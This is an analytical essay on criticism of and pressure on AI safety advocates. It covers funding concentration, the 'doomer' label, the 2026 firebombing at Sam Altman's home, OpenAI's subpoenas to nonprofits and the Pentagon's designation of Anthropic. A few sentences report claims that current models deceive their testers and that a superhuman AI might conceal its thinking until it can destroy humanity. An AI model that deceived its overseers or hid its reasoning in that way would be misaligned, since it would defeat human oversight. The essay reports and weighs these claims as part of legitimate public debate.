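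People tend to confuse concentrated funding, undisclosed funding and fake grassroots support, but proof of the first is not proof of either of the others. Suppose a family foundation gives $10 million to ten clean-air groups. If it lists the gifts on its website, the funding is concentrated but open. If it routes the money through an intermediary that hides its name, the funding is undisclosed. If the groups then hire actors to pose as worried parents at a hearing, the grassroots support is fake.

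AI safety funding is concentrated. Many of the field's best-known figures share donors and speak at the same effective altruism conferences, as Transformer notes. But the money comes from more than one source. PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), and most of the institute's money came from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. Defenders can also argue that somebody had to fund a subject that governments and universities had neglected. That explains the concentration, but lawmakers still have good reason not to treat ten grantees of one foundation as ten independent witnesses.

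Open Philanthropy published its grants, including those to Horizon and RAND, so the funding arrangements Politico described in 2023 were not hidden. Still, a senator advised by a fellow may not know who pays the fellow's salary without asking. The term "dark money" better fits some of the later election spending, because certain safety-linked groups do not name their donors.

Nothing in this record shows fake grassroots support. In March 2026 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office to demand an end to the AI race. Transformer reported a crowd of between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. This suggests that no donor paid for the crowd, since a donor would presumably have wanted a larger and more diverse one.

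Advocates sometimes overstate how many people support them. PauseAI maintains that most people already agree that advanced AI development should be paused. Americans are uneasy about AI. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (Angelo, 2026) reports an NBC News poll in which 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively and 46 percent negatively. But in a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Disliking AI because of jobs or electricity bills is not the same as supporting a movement to prevent human extinction.

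Some insiders share the critics' unease. A survey asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's biggest mistakes, and insularity was among the main complaints. Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said that from the outside "it's difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations" when they lead to the same results as seeking power would.

### "Doomers" and the argument from ideology

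"Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. It fits Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Critics apply it much more widely. In April 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described two extremes in remarks quoted by Angelo. He said one side imagines everybody painting watercolours in beach houses, while the other, the doomers, has a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity".

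Critics who use the label argue that these beliefs come from a small circle of effective altruists and online rationalists whose habits of reasoning favour extreme conclusions. They say the circle multiplies even a tiny probability by the death of everyone alive and gets a result that outweighs any ordinary concern. They conclude that outsiders should treat the circle's forecasts as they would a sect's.

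A better criticism is that some of the forecasts are hard to test. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the safety community has no standard argument to answer, and they treat Yudkowsky's as the closest to one. They have a stake in the outcome because they founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, but the problem they raise is real. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, writes that a superhuman AI may not reveal what it is thinking until it is ready to wipe humanity out. If so, good behaviour by such a system would not be reassuring, and it is hard to see what observation would count against the theory before it was too late. Researchers can check the narrower claims that many other advocates make, such as the claim that current models sometimes deceive the people testing them.

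A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book took the same approach and called their central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions. This objection is much more useful than "doomer" because it makes clear what the other side would have to show.

Yudkowsky's near-certainty that AI will cause human extinction is a minority view, but the weaker belief that it might is not a fringe one. Hundreds of computer scientists have signed a statement warning of this risk, along with Nobel laureates and the heads of several AI companies. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* points out that the public first heard such warnings from the executives, and suggests that they were partly a sales tactic. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) overstates the agreement when it cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell for a "consensus view" among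 the foremost experts, since Yann LeCun, one of the most cited researchers in the field, has rejected the idea for years.

The laws in dispute don't require anybody to accept that AI could cause human extinction. California's SB 53 also covers disasters far smaller than that. Five months after his remarks about doomers, Lehane himself wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements (Lehane, 2026).

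### When an origin matters

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing, when he pictured a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because experiments support it, and how he thought of it does not matter. Similarly, spreading through a blog does not weaken the argument that companies cannot yet control very capable AI.

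Ideology, like a commercial motive, matters most when listeners have to take a claim on trust. A senator who cannot follow the technical argument relies on the judgement of the people making it, and should want to know whether they reached their views independently or joined the field because they already held them. Ideology also helps predict conduct, because people who seek or already hold power over AI will use that power according to their values.

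The second of these concerns was at issue in a dispute in November 2026. On 25 November, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said humans should stay in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

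Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, as Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Both accounts could be accurate. Axios described what some employees believe, and Amodei described his own view and the company's policy. His distinction is sound for driving but harder to apply to cases such as an AI that allocates hospital beds, which completes a task but also decides who gets treated. Nobody has shown how many employees hold the view or whether it has influenced how Anthropic builds Claude, and Wang and Altman, as direct competitors, benefit from the suspicion. Still, the public has a legitimate interest in what the people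 building such systems think of human control.

The episode fits poorly with the doomer stereotype. Someone who would welcome rule by superintelligent AI and a PauseAI member who wants nobody to build it agree on little except how powerful the technology may become. Evidence about some of Anthropic's staff is therefore not evidence about advocates in general.

### The complaint from the left

Critics on the left agree that AI does harm but object to which harms safety advocates emphasize. The Brookings Institution wrote in 2025 that the dominant discussion of AI safety serves technological institutions and rich countries, "privileging abstract future scenarios over pressing sociotechnical harms". Transformer, which quotes the passage, gives examples of people the discussion leaves out: women humiliated by strangers with fake sexual images, and content moderators in Nairobi who view traumatic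 material for a couple of dollars an hour. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley regards effective altruists as left-wing, while the left in Washington thinks they "are the devil".

Talk of extinction does not necessarily reduce concern for these people. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with about 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants who read about catastrophic AI risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation. Overall, they remained more concerned about the present harms.

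Legislators' time and donors' money are different, because an hour or a dollar spent on one problem can't be spent on another. The critics have some support here, since safety advocates have acted as if they also believed in a trade-off. Transformer reports that the safety community long worried that taking up ordinary concerns would push extinction off the agenda. SB 53 is a partial counterexample, since labour groups and safety groups backed it together. A proper test would be whether bills on deepfakes or workplace surveillance stalled where catastrophic-risk bills advanced.

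### The attack of 10 April 2026

In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) gave the government's sworn account of the attack. At about 3:37 a.m. Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses Altman owns in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and nobody reported an injury. At about 5 a.m. he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters and struck the glass doors with a chair. According to security staff, he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document in three parts.

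In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman. He listed the names and addresses of apparent AI executives, board members and investors, and wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example". The second part was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. The same day, he emailed a version to people at his former college, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026).

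Moreno-Gama faces federal explosives and firearms charges and state charges that include attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder in May, and his public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" and was having a mental health crisis, the Associated Press (2026) reported. A court heard in July that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution. Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis but that the defence was not pursuing that option for now, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The charges remain unproven, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

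Two days after the fire, police arrested two people over gunfire near Altman's home. Early reports called it a second attack. OpenAI said the gunfire had nothing to do with Altman, and the pair reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

### The accused man's links to protest groups

Moreno-Gama had spent time in the online spaces of groups that oppose AI development. About two years before the attack, he joined PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform, under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war on thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. There he called AI development "a race to the grave", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*. In December 2025 he wrote that it was "time to actually act".

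PauseAI counted 34 messages from him and said none explicitly called for violence, though its moderators had issued a warning over an ambiguous one. He held no role in the group and attended no events. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began to delete his messages, as was usual after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realized investigators might need them. Stop AI, a separate group that favours civil disobedience, said he had joined its forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He stopped posting when he heard it would. Both groups have an interest in distancing themselves from him, but investigators can check the messages.

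An earlier case involved someone more central to the movement, Stop AI co-founder Sam Kirchner. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to its offices and "murder people". He had allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared, and no attack followed. Goldman reported in April 2026 that he was still missing. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said she had earlier expelled Stop AI's founders because they wanted to break the law.

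### Who blamed whom

Two days after the fire, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI and a technology investor, wrote that the doomers should "take a serious look at what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). He also called the attack the "logical outcome" of the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Lehane said that some ideas "do have consequences". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, made the case most carefully, telling Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize young and anxious followers in search of a purpose "even without explicit calls for violence".

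Altman first linked the danger to a critical article about him in the *New Yorker*, and later said he regretted his choice of words. He also acknowledged that much criticism of the industry was sincere, and called on people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026).

Advocacy groups condemned the attack quickly. *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), released by the Future of Life Institute the same day, called it "utterly indefensible". PauseAI rejected all violence and accused some commentators of using a lone man's actions to discredit peaceful advocacy. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thought it wrong to blame the safety community but conceded that arguments about such high stakes "can be misinterpreted as justification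 for extreme action". He wanted continuing work to prevent radicalization.

### Cause, foreseeable risk and silence

The accusation of incitement combines three claims: that the warnings caused the attack, that they foreseeably made such attacks more likely, and that people should therefore stop giving them. An invented case helps separate these claims. Some doctors believe that a popular heart drug kills 1,000 of its million users every year, and they publish their evidence. A man who has read it firebombs the home of the manufacturer's chief executive.

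**The warning caused the attack.** The man would probably have left that house alone if the doctors had kept quiet, so their warning is one cause among several, along with his state of mind and his source for the address. The Altman case is similar. Moreno-Gama's document gives extinction as his reason, and it would be evasive to deny that ideas about AI risk influenced his choice of target. It is unknown whether he would otherwise have turned violent over something else, especially if he was psychotic. It is also unclear whether PauseAI's messages changed him or whether he sought out the server because he was already afraid. Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, suggests another possible cause, the impression that rich people are using their money to keep such fears from getting a fair political hearing.

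**The warning foreseeably raised the risk.** If the doctors' warning raised the yearly chance of an attack on the drug company's executive from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, they could have foreseen that increase, even though an attack remained unlikely. Extinction warnings plausibly have a similar effect, though nobody knows how large it is, and the Kirchner episode gave advocates notice of the risk five months before the fire. Transformer observes that decades of warnings about climate change have not produced the attacks on oil executives that one would expect if such messages reliably radicalized people. The comparison is limited because climate change is slow, while some AI forecasts give humanity only a few years.

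Other hostility to AI has little to do with extinction. Days before the Altman attack, someone fired into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and Gibson found a note that read "No data centers". Princeton University's Bridging Divides Initiative counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. Many of the Instagram users who cheered the Altman attack seemed to be members of the public angry at billionaires.

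Stopping the warning because it might lead to violence would be indefensible unless the warning was close to baseless. If the doctors are right and regulators withdraw the drug, the warning saves about 1,000 lives a year. If there is only a one in ten chance that they are right, it still saves 100 lives a year on average, against nine additional attacks per thousand years. Whether the doctors should keep warning people therefore depends on the evidence about the drug, which the objection about violence was meant to bypass. Yudkowsky makes the same point about AI, arguing that a belief isn't false just because somebody might use it to argue for violence.

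Silence might not even reduce the danger. PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone with nobody to urge restraint. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, similarly warned that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment. However, Moreno-Gama had found a peaceful movement and allegedly attacked anyway, so having such an outlet does not guarantee that someone will remain peaceful.

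### Whether belief in extinction justifies violence

The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* argues that if extinction is even modestly likely, a utilitarian, who judges acts only by their total consequences, will at some point start to see petitioning alone as a failure of duty. The article acknowledges that prominent advocates have condemned violence but says they have never explained why their premises don't lead to it.

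Yudkowsky's reason is that violence would not work. If one company were ruined, others would buy the chips it had ordered, and if a researcher were killed, another would soon make the same discoveries. He argues that stopping 5 percent of AI research would only delay extinction slightly, whereas an international ban could prevent it. He compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would not work however desperate someone was. The drug case supports his argument, since the company would appoint a new chief executive and go on selling.

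This is a good reply to a utilitarian, but it rests on a factual judgement that a desperate person may not share. Such a person could come to believe that fear would drive researchers out of the field. *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, avoids this problem by holding that such violence would be immoral even if it were effective. Most people already reason this way when they say that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient, even to save five others with the organs.

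Critics also cite Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, in which he urged governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was describing how states might enforce an international ban, and he has since explained that he meant force that everyone can predict and avoid by obeying the law. Nearly every law is backed by such force, so calling the article an incitement to firebombing misreads it. But he also wrote that governments should fear a shooting conflict between nations less than a breach of the ban, which a reader can fairly find alarming as foreign policy.

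Some of his opponents have been far more reckless. Mowshowitz collected posts that taunted advocates as cowards or frauds for not being violent, including one that asked Elmore why she didn't bomb a data centre. The concern about how words affect unstable believers applies to these posts too.

### What speakers still owe

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish a speaker for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. A book that predicts extinction and calls for a treaty falls far short of that standard. Wright also says that speakers are not morally responsible for violence they neither espoused nor meant to encourage, though he thinks they should still learn which kinds of speech make it more likely.

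Advocates still have a duty of care, which the drug case roughly illustrates. The doctors should publish the death rate and say how sure they are of it. They don't need to call the chief executive a murderer, because that gives patients no information about the drug and could direct an angry man's hatred at the executive. Mowshowitz takes much the same position on AI. He thinks advocates should say that superintelligence will probably kill everyone, if they believe it, but should stop calling developers "evil" or "mass murderers" and stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves.

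A few advocates have used violent language. John Sherman, a podcast host, told listeners that once the public understood the AI race, the proper reaction would be to "walk to the labs across the country and burn them down". The Center for AI Safety parted with him when clips of his remarks surfaced, a little over two weeks after hiring him to run its public engagement. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the work down.

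The duty applies to anyone with an audience, including the executives who predict disaster while raising money and the San Francisco newspaper that printed Altman's address in a story about attacks on his home. Organizers also have a duty to warn others, because they may see trouble before the police do. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reports that when Kirchner disappeared in November 2025, Stop AI told security staff at the major AI companies and published a warning that he might be a danger to himself or others.

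## Subpoenas, contracts and other official and legal pressure

Official and legal pressure differs from criticism because it burdens its targets whether or not their arguments are sound. AI safety advocates can answer someone who calls them "doomers" with an argument, but a subpoena leaves them with a deadline and a legal bill even if they are right about AI.

Companies and officials often have proper reasons to impose such costs, so a cost alone does not show that anyone wanted to silence a critic. Three tests help to tell:

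- Does the actor hold power over the target?
- Is the cost tied to what the target has said?
- Does the actor have an independent reason, one that would have led to the same act if the target had kept quiet?

Suppose a baker criticizes the mayor and a fire inspector arrives the next morning. The mayor has power over the baker and the timing is suspicious, but if a neighbour had reported smoke, the city would probably have sent the inspector anyway. The scale of the response also matters. A report of smoke can justify shutting down the oven, but not ordering every grocer in town to stop buying the baker's bread.

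By these tests, David Sacks's posts accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering were criticism. He held a White House position when he wrote them, but he attached no penalty to them.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, sued to stop the company's move away from its nonprofit structure. OpenAI countersued in April 2025, accusing Musk of a campaign to harm it. In a US federal lawsuit, each side's lawyers can subpoena documents from outsiders without first asking a judge. An outsider must comply, object, or ask a court to cancel the subpoena, and can be punished for ignoring it.

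*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that in early August 2025 OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy came to the door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. According to a news report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, OpenAI wanted documents about any role Musk had played in founding Encode, and any communications between Encode, Musk and Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg. Musk had reportedly tried to bring Zuckerberg into a bid for OpenAI. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also used the subpoena to seek information about Encode's financial backers. Calvin replied that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it, and had nothing to do with SB 53.

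OpenAI also subpoenaed The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said he would happily have answered a question about Musk's money with "man I wish". He wrote in a post quoted by Fortune that OpenAI instead asked for what amounted to a list of everyone the group had talked to about the company's restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* counted at least seven subpoena recipients, including the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation, which had led a petition asking California's attorney general to block the restructuring.

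Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit. He said Encode had taken Musk's side in court without fully disclosing its funding. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with others who had a "commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI".

Kwon's explanation is strongest for Encode, which had filed an amicus brief (advice to a court from a non-party) supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk had paid for the brief. It also had some basis for questioning the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk gave $10 million in 2015. Many of the other subpoena recipients had filed nothing in the case. A list of the journalists Johnston had spoken to would also tell OpenAI little about Musk but a good deal about how its critics worked.

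The deputy served Calvin with the subpoena while California's legislature was still debating SB 53. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case to intimidate the bill's supporters. He also alleged that OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to "gut" the bill by exempting companies that work with the federal government on testing AI. A letter making that request would be ordinary lobbying, which Encode could oppose by writing to the governor itself, but a letter like that would not satisfy a subpoena.

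Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. He added that the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". The Verge's *OpenAI allegedly sent police to an AI regulation advocate's door* reported his comments and Calvin's statement that he had not handed over any of the requested documents. Newsom had already signed SB 53 when Calvin made the story public in October.

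The subpoenas gave OpenAI real legal power over these groups, and it chose at least some of them because of their public positions. It had an independent reason to question Encode about Musk, but much less reason to demand The Midas Project's contacts. It hasn't been proven that anyone at OpenAI meant to frighten the bill's supporters. The best evidence would be internal messages about how the company chose whom to subpoena.

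### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The term usually describes the danger that an enemy will tamper with something the military buys, for example by hiding a flaw in a router. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

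American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed them to use it for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. With both limits in place, the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

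That autumn the department demanded a new contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for that kind of warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. He said he might instead obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The government then took four steps, which vary greatly in scope.

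| Step | Whom it affected | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's order of 27 February | Every federal agency, which had to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin ruled it unlawful in August |
| Hegseth's order of the same day | Every military contractor, which had to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful in August |
| Designation under a procurement law dating from 2010 | Suppliers of the department's national security systems | Lin set it aside in August |
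| Exclusion under a supply-chain security law of 2018 | The department and contractors whose work feeds into its systems | An appeals court upheld it in September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The official reasons come mainly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that the company wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that Anthropic had told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad.

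A commander might reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier he has to call first. The claim about disabling Claude is weaker. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The two limits were only written terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Amodei had also told the department that he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation the executive had asked about.

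Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had given one court exclusive authority over the 2018 law. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The government won the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on 25 September, when a D.C. Circuit panel ruled two to one for the department. The majority read the 2018 law broadly enough to cover a supplier with good motives. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as writing that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic might be unable to alter a deployed model, but it trains every new version, and the department will need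 new versions.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the same law was aimed at deliberate subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases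 since 2018.

### Punishment or procurement

The argument that this was a procurement dispute starts from the department's freedom to choose its suppliers, which Lin also accepted. If the department wants a tool it can use for every lawful purpose, it does not have to buy one with exceptions. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical technology creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. The timing gives this view some support, because Anthropic had advocated AI regulation for years and the department acted only after the company refused the contract term.

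The government's conduct does not fit well with its stated fear of sabotage, however. Hegseth offered to accept a signed contract, which would not have protected him if Anthropic might secretly sabotage its models. He also threatened to compel Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, which he would have had little reason to do if he feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April the government was discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model, in cybersecurity.

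Government officials' statements suggest another motive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. She ruled that the government had failed to show it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly.

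The D.C. Circuit majority found no such link, holding that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing the term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. The two courts were partly answering different questions, since a government might resent being defied in the newspapers even if it cared little about Anthropic's support for AI laws. They also reviewed different acts, as Lin ruled on both February orders while the appeals court considered only the exclusion under the 2018 law.

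The four steps should therefore be judged separately. Ending the department's own use of Claude was a procurement decision, even if officials were also angry. Keeping Claude out of contractors' military work can be defended on the same grounds, though the courts disagree about the legal definition. Forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic, and ordering civilian agencies to drop it, went far beyond the department's need for an unrestricted tool. For example, a company that supplies the army with boots does not endanger soldiers by using Claude to write advertisements. These wider orders look like punishment, and the evidence suggests it was more for publicly resisting the department over two safety limits than for lobbying for AI laws such as SB 53.

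### Senator Cruz and the Centre for the Governance of AI

Official inquiries put pressure on advocacy groups even when no charges follow, because a group under suspicion may need lawyers and may lose partners. On 21 November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit known as GovAI. He asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organizations had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires certain people and groups that do political work in the United States for foreign interests to register and disclose that work, and a wilful violation is a crime.

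According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), Cruz said GovAI had co-hosted an AI policy conference in San Francisco, lobbied federal lawmakers and officials, submitted comments to federal agencies, and spoken at a Senate forum on AI. Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024) reported that GovAI said it was aware of the request.

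Cruz could not bring a case himself, and he was writing to an attorney general from the other party who had two months left in office. His power over GovAI was indirect, although he became the committee's chairman in January 2025. All four activities he listed were forms of speech. But the registration law applies regardless of a group's opinion of AI, which gave him a reason independent of GovAI's views. The public has a fair interest in knowing when foreign organizations lobby Congress.

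In his press release, he nevertheless described the problem as Europeans trying to "hamstring US AI development", which is an objection to the views themselves. A neutral inquiry would apply the same questions to foreign organizations that lobby for lighter rules. It would also have to account for the act's exemptions, under which many representatives of private foreign organizations may register as ordinary lobbyists instead.

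### Evidence of a chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people keep quiet because they fear a penalty. It is hard to measure, since a group that decides not to testify or publish usually leaves no record of the decision. Most of the evidence in these cases comes from the people being pressured, who have an interest in describing the pressure as severe.

The nonprofits' evidence is testimony about cost and fear. Recipients and legal experts interviewed for *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* said that the subpoenas seemed like an intimidation campaign with real costs. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports similar complaints about both OpenAI and Sacks. The burden is plausible for Encode, which Fortune described as a three-person nonprofit. If answering a subpoena took 50 hours of a lawyer's time at $600 an hour, it would cost $30,000. That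 would be a trivial expense for OpenAI, but a group of three might have to postpone a project to pay it. Still, Calvin and Johnston responded by publicizing the subpoenas, which did not stop SB 53.

Anthropic's losses are better documented, though many of the figures come from its own executives. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about the government's measures. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The company estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Its revenue grew rapidly, but Lin had suspended most of the measures in March, so the growth does not disprove the estimate.

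Anthropic's loss of military work appears more lasting. In September, the Defense Department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's systems by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

None of this silenced Anthropic. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it said the company had not shown that "its speech has been chilled" during the lawsuit, according to MeriTalk. In August Amodei was still publicly proposing rules for frontier developers. The company took a conciliatory tone towards the government. After its victory before Lin, a spokesperson stressed "working productively with the government". However, free speech law did not require Anthropic to prove that it had stopped speaking. Lin asked whether the measures would deter "a person of ordinary firmness", and the government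 did not dispute that they would.

Other companies may be easier to deter. Trade associations told Lin that members had seen contracts end and partnerships freeze, and that they feared similar treatment without any prior finding against them. In another brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures could discourage professional debate about dangerous uses of AI. They were willing to say so in court, which suggests that the debate had not stopped. Private contract drafts would be better evidence of deterrence, because they could show whether the department's other AI suppliers now accept uses they would earlier have refused.

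## How industry-linked committees try to deter lawmakers

An expensive campaign against one politician can influence hundreds of others, who watch what happens and decide whether to risk the same treatment. This is called deterrence spending. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) describes how AI investors and executives borrowed the tactic from the cryptocurrency industry.

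### The crypto industry's method in 2024

Fairshake, a network of super PACs, got most of its money from the crypto exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune (2024) reported that it entered 2024 with more than $85 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) summarises the method as building an enormous fund, using it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome rules, and giving generously to allies and potential allies in both parties. Fairshake also ran ads on subjects unrelated to crypto.

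Fairshake's first prominent target was Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for the Senate in California. It spent about $10 million against her before the March 2024 primary, which she lost. That autumn it targeted Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. According to Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*, a Fairshake affiliate spent $40.13 million to help his Republican challenger, Bernie Moreno, who won. The network also spent more than $10 million each supporting two Democratic Senate candidates, Ruben Gallego in Arizona and Elissa Slotkin in Michigan, BizFocusHub reported.

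Helping Democrats in two states while attacking one in a third made the threat stronger. As a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten explained in a comment, a group that always backs the same party has influence only where it spends. If it might back either side, every politician has a rival it could fund, so it gains influence even in races where it spends nothing.

The ads focused on whatever unrelated issue was most likely to sway voters, but politicians, who follow campaign filings closely, knew which industry had paid for them and why.

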